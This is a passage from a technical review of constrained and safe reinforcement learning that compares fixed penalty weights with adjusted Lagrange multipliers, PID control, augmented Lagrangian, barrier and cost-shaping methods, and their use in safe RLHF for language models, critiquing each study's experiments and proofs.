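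Tessler and colleagues tested six robots with a torque limit of 25%, using a learned λ and fixed values of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On HalfCheetah, the learned λ gave a reward of 1,547 at a torque of 26.7%, slightly over the limit, while the fixed weight of 0.00001 gave 2,462 at 40.8%. The next fixed weight, 0.1, stopped the robot. It is 10,000 times larger, so a weight between the two might have done as well as the learned λ. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the learned λ and a fixed 0.1 earned almost the same reward (1,032 and 1,012), both well within the limit. On Walker2d, the agent with no penalty stayed within the limit at 24.6% and earned 3,364, while the learned λ earned 592. The experiments show that an adjusted multiplier often beats a badly chosen weight, but because the fixed weights were so far apart, they give much less evidence about how it compares with a well-chosen one.

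### A finer sweep

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried many more weights. They used four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, in which a small robot has to drive round a circle, reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. For each task they trained PPO at 25 fixed values of λ, from 0 up to 2 on the Circle task, 7.5 on Goal and 8 on Button. They did ten runs of 10 million steps at each value, each with a different random seed. They plotted the return (total reward) and the constraint cost over the last 5% of training against λ. The best fixed weight is the one at which the cost curve crosses the limit of 25.

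That weight differed from task to task, and the curves showed no pattern for predicting it. Setting the weight higher as a precaution kept lowering the return.

On Circle and Goal, the basic multiplier update ended with the same return and cost as the best fixed weight. On Button and Push, it ended with a higher return. In theory, no policy within the budget can beat the constrained optimum, so the fixed weight must not have reached that optimum on those two tasks by the end of training.

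Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the agent learned. The adjusted λ started at 0.001, so the agent first learned the task with almost no penalty and then learned to be safer. With the fixed weight, the agent faced the full penalty before it could do anything useful, and its return rose more slowly. Tessler and colleagues had predicted this problem, and Knox and colleagues' rising collision weight is meant to avoid it. A multiplier that starts near zero produces a similar rising schedule without anyone designing it. A run that started with a weight of zero and then switched to the best fixed weight would test how much of the advantage comes from the schedule alone. On Push, the training curves had also not levelled off, so the fixed weight might have caught up with more training.

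Across the four tasks, return rose almost in a straight line with cost, so the limit of 25 matters less to these results than one might expect. Suppose return = a + s × cost. The weighted objective is then a + (s − λ) × cost, which favors the highest cost when λ is below s and the lowest when λ is above it. At λ = s every cost scores the same, so, as in the two-route problem, no fixed weight singles out the right policy. A limit of 10 would need nearly the same weight as a limit of 25, but a small error in the weight could change the cost a lot. In real training the switch is less sharp, and averaging over seeds makes it look less sharp still, since an average cost of 25 over ten seeds can come from some runs near 5 and others near 45. With an adjusted multiplier, changing the limit means changing one number in the update, though the multiplier may still take a while to settle.

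The revised version of the study (2026) extends the comparison to eight tasks by adding ones in which a robot must limit its speed, and includes limits of 10 for navigation and 400 for speed. It also reports a preliminary test on Circle of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, at 15 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. With five seeds per weight, soft actor-critic gave a worse trade-off than PPO, and one with a different shape. In theory λ* depends on the task and the budget, but the value a sweep finds also depends on the learning algorithm.

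### Why the multiplier oscillates

Stooke and colleagues observe that when the basic update overshoots, the multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, and the two-route problem is simple enough to show where the lag comes from. Let the probability p of the short route change gradually, at a rate equal to the slope of the weighted objective, while λ follows the basic update with speed α:

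dp/dt = 4 − λ,  dλ/dt = α(p − 0.25).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 0.25),

which is the equation of a spring without friction. As long as the swings stay between 0 and 1, p circles around 0.25 forever. When contacts are at their highest, λ is still rising, and it peaks a quarter of a cycle later, when contacts have come back down to the allowed 0.25.

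In the speed problem, where the task cost is 8(1 − x)², the same steps give an extra term:

d²x/dt² + 16 dx/dt + α(x − 0.25) = 0.

The 16 comes from the curvature of the task cost, and it damps the oscillation. More generally, Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the curvature of the task cost plus λ times the curvature of the constraint cost determines how well the oscillation dies down. Stooke and colleagues build on this result.

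Stooke and colleagues add friction through the multiplier itself. Their rule is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch it sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the average cost minus the budget, and I is the running sum of past values of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are fixed gains that the designer chooses. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is essentially the basic update. A proportional term supplies the missing friction by adding K_P dp/dt to the left side of the spring equation.

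In the earlier example, three batches exceeded the budget of 25 by 15, 7 and 2 unsafe steps, and the basic update took λ to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98. A proportional term with K_P = 0.05 adds 0.75, 0.35 and 0.1, so λ becomes 1.55, 1.29 and 1.08. λ now jumps after the first overrun and then falls as the cost comes down. The derivative term adds nothing because the cost is falling. If the cost rose from 20 to 24 in a later batch, that term would raise λ before the agent had broken the limit.

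Stooke and colleagues found that making the basic update faster also reduces the oscillation in cost, but lowers the return. On a button-pressing task with a simulated four-legged robot, an integral gain of 0.1 removed the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes with every noisy estimate and the robot had little chance to learn the task. A gain of 0.001 plus a proportional term kept the cost nearly as steady and the return high. In all four tasks they examined, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral gains.

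### Large multipliers and changing scales

A multiplier that responds quickly can also become large, and the policy's update grows with it. At λ = 99 the safety part of the gradient has a weight of 99 where the task part has 1, and a single step can wreck the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(task return − λ × constraint cost) / (1 + λ).

At λ = 4 the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and at λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99. For any given λ the best policy is the same as before, since the division changes only the size of the steps. All their experiments use it, including those with the basic update, so the gains from PID control do not come from the rescaling. (A fixed penalty βc inside the objective escapes it, however. With β = 99 and λ = 0, the division changes nothing and the steps are as large as ever.)

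They also keep separate critics for reward and constraint cost, unlike RCPO. A single critic trained to predict r − λc becomes wrong as soon as λ changes. If a state leads to 10 units of future constraint cost, raising λ from 1 to 2 makes the critic's prediction off by 10 until it relearns. With separate critics, changing λ changes how the two predictions are weighted but not the predictions themselves.

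Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy, but it multiplies λ* by 10, so a controller tuned for the original rewards adjusts λ too slowly for the scaled ones. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the safety gradient to the same length as the task gradient, so that λ = 1 gives the two equal influence. With this correction, the learning curves in a goal-reaching task almost coincided when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues lacked this correction and named that as a main limitation, since some of the variation in the best fixed weight may have come only from the units of the reward. The revised version applies a similar scaling.

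### Does PID control help in other hands?

Spoor and colleagues also compared the basic update with a PID rule at a cost limit of 25, averaging results over six seeds. The best return is the highest a run reached while its cost was within the limit. The share of steps over the limit covers the steps from when the run first came within it.

| Task | Basic update: best return | Steps over limit | PID: best return | Steps over limit |
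|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control made λ smoother on every task, but it gave clearly better results only on Circle and Push. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it moves the stability problem into the choice of gains. This seems right, although their own gains were not a strong test of the method. They set K_P and K_I both to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. When K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds no more to λ than one extra round of accumulation would, so it provides very little damping. On the corresponding Safety Gym task with the same limit, Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001.

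The low gains may also explain the failure on Goal. If the cost stays 30 above the limit, each update raises λ by 0.003. At that rate, λ would take almost 1,700 updates to reach 5, which is within the range of fixed weights tried on that task. With 20,000 steps per update, this is more than 33 million steps.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method that adds the remaining safety budget to the state, reports no significant difference between PID control and the basic update after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both had a task score of 2.91. The average safety cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the basic update, but in the worst 1% of episodes it was at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with the basic update.

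This scoring method somewhat favours oscillation, because a run that crosses the limit many times has many chances to record a high return just below it. Spoor and colleagues defend picking the best policy from the whole run, arguing that Lagrangian methods only approach the limit over time and were never meant to enforce it during training. That is reasonable in a simulator, provided somebody tests the chosen policy again on new episodes, but it does not help a robot that learns on the street.

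### The same comparison on a language model

Language models raise the same conflict between two scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A refusal is safe but usually unhelpful, so a single preference score mixes safety with helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and on labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless. The labels set the zero point of the cost, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below.

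Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two. Because costs can be negative, neither limit rules out violations. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3.

They trained with PPO, two critics' worth of advantages and the same division by 1 + λ. RLHF also charges the model for drifting away from the model it started from, and Dai and colleagues found a neat way to protect this charge from the multiplier. They subtract half of the charge k from the reward and add the other half to the cost:

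[(r − k/2) − λ(c + k/2)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) − k/2.

The penalty for drift keeps the same weight regardless of λ. If all of it had stayed in the reward, its weight would have shrunk to 1/(1 + λ), and the model would have been freer to drift when λ was high.

The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, so λ can never reach zero. Each update adds α × λ × (average cost − budget) to ln λ. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the budget, λ rises from 1 to about 1.08, but from 0.1 it rises by less than 0.001. A multiplier that has fallen low while the average cost was under budget is therefore slow to rise again.

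Dai and colleagues trained models on r − νc with seven fixed weights ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the adjusted multiplier did better than both. The grid is finer than the one Tessler and colleagues used, and it extends below and above the useful range. However, a weight between those tested, such as 1.5 or 3, might have matched the multiplier. Also, GPT-4 judged safety, whereas the multiplier was adjusted using the cost model.

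Over all three rounds, the share of answers that humans judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. These changes resulted from the whole procedure. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new harmful prompts and added them to the training data, and they trained new reward and cost models in each round.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed weight but, like P3O, penalizes only the excess over the budget d. The objective is the average reward minus w × max(0, average cost − d). According to their theorem, the average cost exceeds d by at most ε if w is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, w would have to be at least 100. The proof treats rewards as non-negative; if they range from −R to R, the same argument requires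 twice that weight. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment, so the guarantee does not cover the models they trained.

They also tried both fixed and varying weights within their own method. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's safety training, moved into the safe region. With a fixed weight of 30, every answer was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. Because the fixed weight was always at least three times as large as the varying one, the comparison is better evidence about how large the weight should be than about whether it should vary.

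In the main test, human judges compared the new method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. The new method won 677 times and lost 455 on harmlessness, and won 602 times and lost 503 on helpfulness. But it also used a new cost model, trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model rated 94 as safe and the new one rated 786 as safe, of which a human expert agreed with 714. So many false alarms raise the measured average cost, which makes an adjusted multiplier rise. A fixed weight still penalises false alarms, but it does not increase in response to them.

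Other successors change the constraint or the training method and do not address the choice between fixed and adjusted weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and compares it with methods that train on a single objective. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters. That paper lists several more: HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

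### The price of a good fixed weight

In these comparisons, the best fixed weight comes from a sweep that most designers would not run. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task, or 2.5 billion simulation steps, to draw one curve. Ten runs with the basic update took 100 million steps. The revised study used 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

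A designer who only wants one good weight could use far fewer runs. A higher weight should give a lower cost, so the designer can try the middle of the range, check whether the agent's cost is above or below the limit, discard half the range and repeat. Five rounds narrow an interval from 0 to 8 to a width of 0.25, and three seeds per round make 15 runs. Noise would make some of these decisions wrong, particularly where return and cost lie on a straight line, and the designer has to repeat the search when the task, the limit or the reward scale changes.

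An adjusted multiplier also needs tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that results are sensitive to the starting value of λ and its learning rate. Setting them too high reduces the return, and setting them too low may let the agent break the limit. PID control has three gains to set. None of these studies compared a fixed weight with an adjusted multiplier after giving both the same number of tuning runs, though that comparison would be the most useful to a designer.

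On the navigation tasks, the best fixed weight made the agent more cautious throughout training than the multiplier did. This would be an advantage on a real robot, where collisions during training can do harm. But to find that weight, a designer has to train other agents with weights that turn out to be too low, and those agents would collide too.

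## Adding a second penalty to a Lagrangian method

Unlike a multiplier, which lags behind the policy, a penalty inside the objective acts immediately. But in the two-route problem, a fixed penalty of β per contact lowered the multiplier and, when β was too large, left the contact budget unused. Several research groups have looked for a penalty that acts as quickly but distorts the result less or not at all.

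### A quadratic term that vanishes at the optimum

Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), keep the multiplier and add a squared term. Their method is called APPO. Let Δ again be the average constraint cost minus the budget. The constraint Δ ≤ 0 is the same as Δ + s = 0, where s ≥ 0 is the unused budget. APPO starts from

ℓ + λ(Δ + s) + (σ/2)(Δ + s)²,

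where σ is a positive penalty factor. For any given policy, the s that minimises this is max(0, −Δ − λ/σ), and substituting it gives the objective

ℓ + (σ/2) × [max(0, Δ + λ/σ)² − (λ/σ)²].

In optimisation, a Lagrangian method with this second penalty is called an augmented Lagrangian method. One more unit of constraint cost adds max(0, λ + σΔ) to the objective, where the plain Lagrangian adds λ. If the policy exceeds the cost limit (Δ > 0), the weight on safety therefore rises immediately, before λ changes. After the policy update, λ is set to max(0, λ + σΔ).

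In the earlier example with a step size of 0.8 and λ starting at 3.9, the delivery robot alternated forever between always and never taking the short route. With APPO, σ = 0.8 and the same starting λ, the best policy is the one that makes the weight equal 4, so 3.9 + 0.8(p − 0.25) = 4 and p = 0.375. λ then rises by 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 to 4, the next best policy is p = 0.25, and nothing changes after that. At λ = 4 the plain Lagrangian gives every p the same score, but the squared term makes p = 0.25 the only minimum. If the policy moves gradually instead of jumping to the best policy, the squared term adds friction to the spring equation, as the proportional term of PID control does.

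The squared term in APPO doesn't move the optimum, because the term and its slope, σΔ, are both zero when the policy uses exactly its budget. The best policy is therefore still p = 0.25 whether σ is 10 or 1,000. A per-step penalty with β = 10 still has a slope of 10 at p = 0.25, which drives the robot off the short route.

The squared term also discourages staying below the limit when λ is positive. At λ = 4, σ = 10 and p = 0.15, the weight on contacts is 3, so the robot gains by taking the short route more often. Dai and colleagues describe the penalty as a warm-up before any violation, because it starts to act λ/σ below the limit. It does act earlier than a penalty that starts at the limit, but below the limit APPO puts less weight on safety than a plain Lagrangian with the same λ, so it doesn't add a safety margin to that method.

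Near the optimum, the constraint violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/σ. This formula is exact in the two-route problem, where if λ is 1 too low, the robot exceeds its contact limit by 0.1 contacts per trip with σ = 10 and by 0.01 with σ = 100. APPO therefore multiplies σ by a fixed factor whenever its measure of violation exceeds 1/σ. However, σ cannot grow indefinitely, because a very large σ makes the objective hard to optimise numerically.

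### What the proofs cover

Dai and colleagues prove that, for any σ above some finite value, the augmented problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one. The theorem applies to the problem solved at each policy update, which estimates the new policy's reward and cost from the old policy's advantages. It does not show that repeated updates converge.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that APPO used the augmented Lagrangian only as inspiration, without theoretical guarantees. They prove convergence for a related algorithm that solves each augmented problem more accurately than the last before updating the multiplier. The guarantee applies to the final policy, so the designer doesn't have to store and mix old policies. The algorithm needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to get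 within ε of the optimum, so halving the error could take 64 times as many.

The proof relies on expected costs being linear in the occupancy measure. It covers policies stored as a table and policies that compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, but not neural networks. On a small grid world, the augmented method converged smoothly, while an ordinary multiplier method oscillated. With neural networks on simulated robots, Lu and colleagues report only that their method performs comparably to PPO with a multiplier.

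*CSPO* applies its quadratic term only after a violation. The method keeps the ordinary λΔ and adds

(α/2) × max(0, Δ)² / ‖∇Δ‖²,

where α is between 0 and 1 and ‖∇Δ‖ measures how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Without the division, the same overspend would produce a violent correction where the cost is sensitive and a feeble one where it is not. With it, a small step removes about the same fraction of the overspend in both places.

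The added term and its slope are zero for every policy within budget, so they drop out of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations that link a constrained optimum to its multiplier. The problem therefore has the same KKT solutions with or without the term. But the term only partly breaks the tie in the two-route problem. At λ = 4, every p above 0.25 now scores worse, while every p from 0 to 0.25 still scores 9.

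### Three sets of results for APPO

Dai and colleagues tested APPO on running under a speed limit, circling, reaching goals and pressing buttons, each with two robots, which made eight tasks. The baselines included a plain Lagrangian method, PID control, P3O and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which solves an approximate constrained problem at each update. APPO's average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks. Among methods within the limit, it had the highest return on six tasks, tied with the plain Lagrangian method on Car Goal, and was slightly behind PID control on Humanoid (4,989.2 against 4,989.8). But the cost estimates on the harder tasks are very uncertain. On Car Button, the average cost was 23.9, with a 95% interval of ±52.3.

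The evidence on oscillation consists of learning curves. On Ant, with a fixed learning rate for the multiplier λ, the plain Lagrangian method adjusted λ too late to keep up with the cost, which swung around the limit. PID control reduced the swings, and APPO's cost settled closest to the limit. APPO also met limits of 60, 103 and 140 on this task.

Two other groups later retested APPO on some of the same tasks. In *P2BPO* (2024), Dey, Dasgupta and Dey compared it with their own method, which replaces the sharp corner of a penalty with a smooth curve that starts below the cost limit. The table compares APPO with a plain Lagrangian method on three tasks that appear in all three papers, with a cost limit of 25. Average cost is in brackets.

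| Task | Tested by | APPO: return (cost) | Plain Lagrangian: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Dai and colleagues | 23.6 (24.3) | 16.2 (22.2) |
| | Dey and colleagues | 6.4 (25) | 15 (20) |
| | *CSPO* | 23.12 (24.3) | 21.78 (22.0) |
| Car Goal | Dai and colleagues | 28.1 (18.5) | 28.1 (20.2) |
| | Dey and colleagues | 4.3 (21) | 14 (21) |
| | *CSPO* | 26.00 (25.0) | 27.70 (26.8) |
| Point Button | Dai and colleagues | 8.6 (20.4) | 6.6 (17.8) |
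| | Dey and colleagues | 1.2 (23) | 4.2 (26) |
| | *CSPO* | 9.01 (25.2) | 9.05 (24.1) |

The large gain on Point Goal shrank in one retest and reversed in the other. Dey and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings the same across tasks, which may have hurt APPO, since the right σ depends on the units of reward and cost. APPO's return on Point Goal varied by a factor of almost four between groups, far more than the squared term could explain. How close a neural network gets to the optimum described by the theorem seems to depend mostly on the implementation.

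*CSPO*'s own method had higher returns than APPO on all three tasks, at 23.79, 27.11 and 10.15, with costs just under 25. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2,008, lower than the 2,798 that PID control reached within the same cost limit.

### A barrier inside the budget

In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty that starts before the agent violates the constraint. They argue that a Lagrangian method does not penalize the agent until it exceeds the limit. This is true while λ is zero, as it often is early in training, but once λ is positive, the method penalizes every unit of constraint cost, even when the agent is within the limit.

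Their method has no separately trained multiplier. It adds a barrier to the objective, with a fixed parameter τ:

B(Δ) = −(1/τ) ln(−Δ)  if Δ ≤ −1/τ²,
B(Δ) = τΔ + (1 + 2 ln τ)/τ  otherwise.

The slope of B acts as the multiplier. Within the budget, it equals 1/(τ × unused budget) until it reaches its maximum. With τ = 20, the default in the 2025 preprint, the slope is 0.05 when one unit of budget remains, 0.5 when 0.1 remains and 5 when 0.01 remains. It reaches its maximum of 20 just before the limit and stays there, so B continues as a straight line, which lets the agent recover from a violation. A pure logarithmic barrier would become infinite at the limit and could not score a policy beyond it.

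In the two-route problem, the robot stops increasing its use of the short route when the slope reaches 4, which happens with 1/(20 × 4) = 0.0125 of the budget left. It therefore settles at p = 0.2375 with a task cost of 9.05, which is 1/τ = 0.05 above the constrained optimum of 9. A larger τ would bring the policy closer to the limit, and in the preprint's tests both return and cost did rise with τ.

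Setting τ too low is worse than making the robot too cautious. With τ = 3, the slope never reaches λ* = 4, and the robot always drives through the crowd. The default τ of 20 would fail in the same way if someone multiplied all task costs by 10, since λ* would then be 40. Much as with the fixed weight in P3O, the designer needs to know that τ exceeds λ*.

The method also pays the agent an intrinsic reward, a bonus that comes from the training code and not from the task. Leaving out some constants, it is

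sigmoid(α₁d − α₂|Δ|) × softmax(k|A_c| / |Δ|).

The sigmoid switches the bonus on near the limit. For example, with d = 25, α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 1, it is 0.92 at the limit, 0.5 at a distance of 2.5 and almost zero at 10. A_c is an action's advantage for constraint cost, and the softmax gives more of the bonus to actions that strongly affect this cost. This is meant to make the agent explore such actions near the limit. As written, though, the absolute value gives an action that raises the cost the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. According to the preprint, the bonus applies only when the policy is moving towards lower cost.

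Yang and colleagues bound the gap between their method and the constrained optimum by m/τ, for m constraints, plus the largest possible contribution of the intrinsic reward. A larger τ shrinks only the first term, which comes from the barrier. The intrinsic reward is scaled to a fixed fraction of the objective's largest value, so the bound does not prove that the method reaches the constrained optimum. The proof also assumes that this optimum is approximately stationary for the new objective. That assumption fails in the two-route problem, where the barrier's slope at p = 0.25 is 20 but would have to be 4 for the point to be stationary. The 1/τ bound for the barrier happens to hold there anyway.

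Another proposition states that the method has fewer total violations than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows as training continues. The preprint's argument compares the guaranteed minimum improvements in the two methods' objectives. A higher guaranteed minimum does not imply a better actual result, let alone fewer violations, so the experiments are better evidence for this claim.

Those experiments used four walking or running robots with a speed limit, and two robots driving in circles. The constraint cost was 1 for each step over the speed limit, and the budget was half of what an unconstrained agent incurred. The seven methods compared included APPO and a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits the size of each policy update. The speed-limit results are averages over six seeds, again with cost in brackets:

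| Robot | Cost limit | Lagrangian TRPO | APPO | Proactive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 (259) | 1,150 (249) | 1,342 (239) |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 (295) | 2,798 (336) | 3,572 (313) |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 (467) | 3,469 (460) | 3,752 (449) |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 (515) | 3,373 (449) | 3,747 (432) |

The proactive method left 3% to 6% of the budget unused and still earned higher returns than APPO, which used nearly all of it or slightly more. APPO must therefore have stopped short of the constrained optimum, and on these tasks its incomplete learning reduced its returns more than the barrier's caution reduced those of the proactive method. On the circle tasks, the preprint reports that the proactive method again had the highest returns, with costs of about 89 against a limit of 100.

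Here too, the evidence on oscillation comes mostly from plotted curves, but the tables show how much results vary between seeds. On HalfCheetah, the 95% interval for cost was ±294 with Lagrangian TRPO, ±16 with the proactive method and ±4 with APPO. The safety margin was also thin. When Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents on ten new seeds, the average cost was just over the limit on both Hopper (252.5) and Ant (465.9).

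### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a safety weight instead of subtracting a penalty. At each step, they add the constraint cost so far in the episode to a critic's prediction of the cost still to come. If this total is C, the agent receives its ordinary reward times

f = [bᵈ / (bᵈ − 1)] × (1 − b^(C − d)).

With the paper's settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is 1 when C = 0, 0.89 at 23, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. Because C includes a prediction, an agent can lose reward before it does anything unsafe, even if the underlying cost is always 0 or 1. The training code also accounts for the policy's effect on the predicted cost, and in an ablation the agent learned substantially more slowly without this.

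With a multiplicative penalty, multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the penalty by 10, so the best policy stays the same. A fixed subtractive weight would need retuning. But the multiplicative method assumes positive rewards. In the two-route problem, the rewards are −10 and −6. With d = 0.25 and one contact, f is about −5.3, so the robot would receive −6 × −5.3, or about +32, for driving through the crowd.

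Adding 20 to both rewards fixes the sign, but then the robot never takes the short route and leaves the whole budget unused, so the modulated and constrained problems have different solutions here. The budget of 0.25 applies to the average cost, but the weight depends on the cost of the current trip, and any trip with a contact exceeds 0.25. Zhang and Guo do not prove that the two problems are equivalent. They present the weight as a smooth approximation to a rule that leaves the reward unchanged when the predicted total is within the limit and otherwise replaces it with a large negative number.

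The tests cover six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each, and the results are reported as learning curves. The method kept the cost close to 25 and achieved a higher return than PPO with a multiplier on all six. Raising b from 3 to 4 enforced the limit better but slightly reduced the return.

Part of the improvement may come from a looser limit early in training. The limit falls from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps, because the critic's early predictions are poor and the agent needs to explore. Without this schedule, the return on the harder Point Goal task was much lower and varied more between runs. A Lagrangian method could use the same schedule, and comparing the two methods when both use it would show how much the multiplication itself contributes.

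## AutoCost: what happens when a sparse constraint cost is made dense

APPO, the barrier and the reward scaling change how training responds to the constraint cost c, but not c itself. A designer can also make c dense, which gives the agent an earlier signal of danger but changes what the limit means.

### Counting unsafe steps

Ray and colleagues use Safety Gym's default 0-or-1 cost in all of the benchmark's tasks, although the task reward is dense, with a bonus for any progress towards the goal. They defend their cost rate partly by arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. This is much truer of a count of unsafe steps than of a sum of distances. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends 0-or-1 costs because they are easier to specify. A designer who will accept an event on 2% of steps can set the limit at 2% without choosing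 a scale for the cost.

Ray and colleagues mention that Safety Gym users can configure other cost functions, but the standard tasks turn every positive cost into 1, according to Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020). A robot that clips the edge of a hazard therefore incurs the same cost on that step as one that stands in the middle of a hazard and knocks over a vase. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation gives a graded formula for hazards, which are circles on the ground: the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre, all multiplied by a constant. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula with a constant of 1.

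A graded cost of this kind is still sparse, because it is zero outside the hazard. A robot inside the hazard can use the cost to learn which way leads out, but a robot approaching the hazard gets no signal from it.

The critic can supply some warning. If a robot is sure to spend one step in a hazard three steps from now, the correct prediction is γ³, or about 0.97 with γ = 0.99. But the critic can only learn this from episodes with violations, and a fairly safe agent produces few of them. With episodes of 1,000 steps and batches of 30,000, an agent that averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode gives the critic about three unsafe steps per batch. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods with no memory of past experience have to keep having unsafe events in order to learn about them. (In continuous time, a 0-or-1 cost can also make the correct prediction jump between neighbouring states,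 a problem that Wang and colleagues address.)

### A limit of zero that still allows violations

The shortage of examples matters most when the limit is zero, because the agent loses its training signal as it approaches zero cost. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a multiplier) in Safety Gym with limits of 0.5 and 0. The average cost settled at about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but with a limit of 0, both methods still had violations after training converged.

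It isn't entirely clear what a cost of 0.5 means here, because He and colleagues describe the usual cost as an indicator but give the graded formula for hazards in their appendix. With an indicator, 0.5 means one unsafe step every two episodes on average. With the graded formula and, for example, a hazard of radius 0.2, no step can cost more than 0.2, so an average of 0.5 takes at least 2.5 unsafe steps per episode.

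The AutoCost paper first tests a stricter limit. No policy can have a negative number of violations, but a negative limit might push the agent further from the hazards. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, at a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian did about the same with negative limits as with a limit of zero.

The difference comes from how the two methods enforce a limit. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, choosing a step that should just meet the limit. When no step of the permitted size can meet it, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. A limit of −1 keeps it in this mode. PPO-Lagrangian always combines the two objectives, and He and colleagues say that a negative limit leaves its penalty roughly the same at each update. Under the standard update rule, however, the multiplier λ should drift upwards,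 because a limit of −1 adds the step size η to it after every batch, even one without violations. But λ multiplies the safety advantages, and in a batch without violations these consist mostly of the critic's errors, so there is little safety signal for a larger λ to amplify.

### Charging for every step towards a hazard

He and colleagues then replaced the sparse cost with a dense one. If D is the distance to the nearest hazard or obstacle, the cost at step t is

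c = max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ).

When the robot moves closer to a hazard, the cost equals how much closer it gets. When it moves away, the cost is zero. Moving from 3 metres away to 2 metres away adds a cost of 1, as does moving from 1 metre away to contact. Moving away does not reduce the total, so a robot that drives past five hazards and gets a metre closer to each accumulates a cost of 5 without entering any.

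With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned much less reward. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. AutoCost concludes that safe reinforcement learning algorithms react differently to the same cost because their designs differ.

A more specific explanation may be that no useful policy can meet the limit of zero, because a robot in an arena with several hazards can hardly reach a goal without ever getting closer to one of them. CPO then focuses on reducing the cost. PPO-Lagrangian keeps some weight on the task as long as λ is finite, so its policy can incur some cost for approaching hazards while still avoiding the hazards themselves. If this is right, PPO-Lagrangian's good result depends partly on when training stopped, because λ keeps rising as long as the limit is not met.

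*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example of how CPO's cost-only updates can lose reward permanently. In a certain room, one action earns a reward and another is unsafe. The best policy enters the room and always takes the rewarding action, which incurs no cost. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the unsafe action there, so entering the room less often may give the largest immediate reduction in cost. The paper proves that CPO never increases the probability of entering in this example. An agent that starts out entering half the time can therefore never earn more than half of the best reward, even though the best policy is safe.

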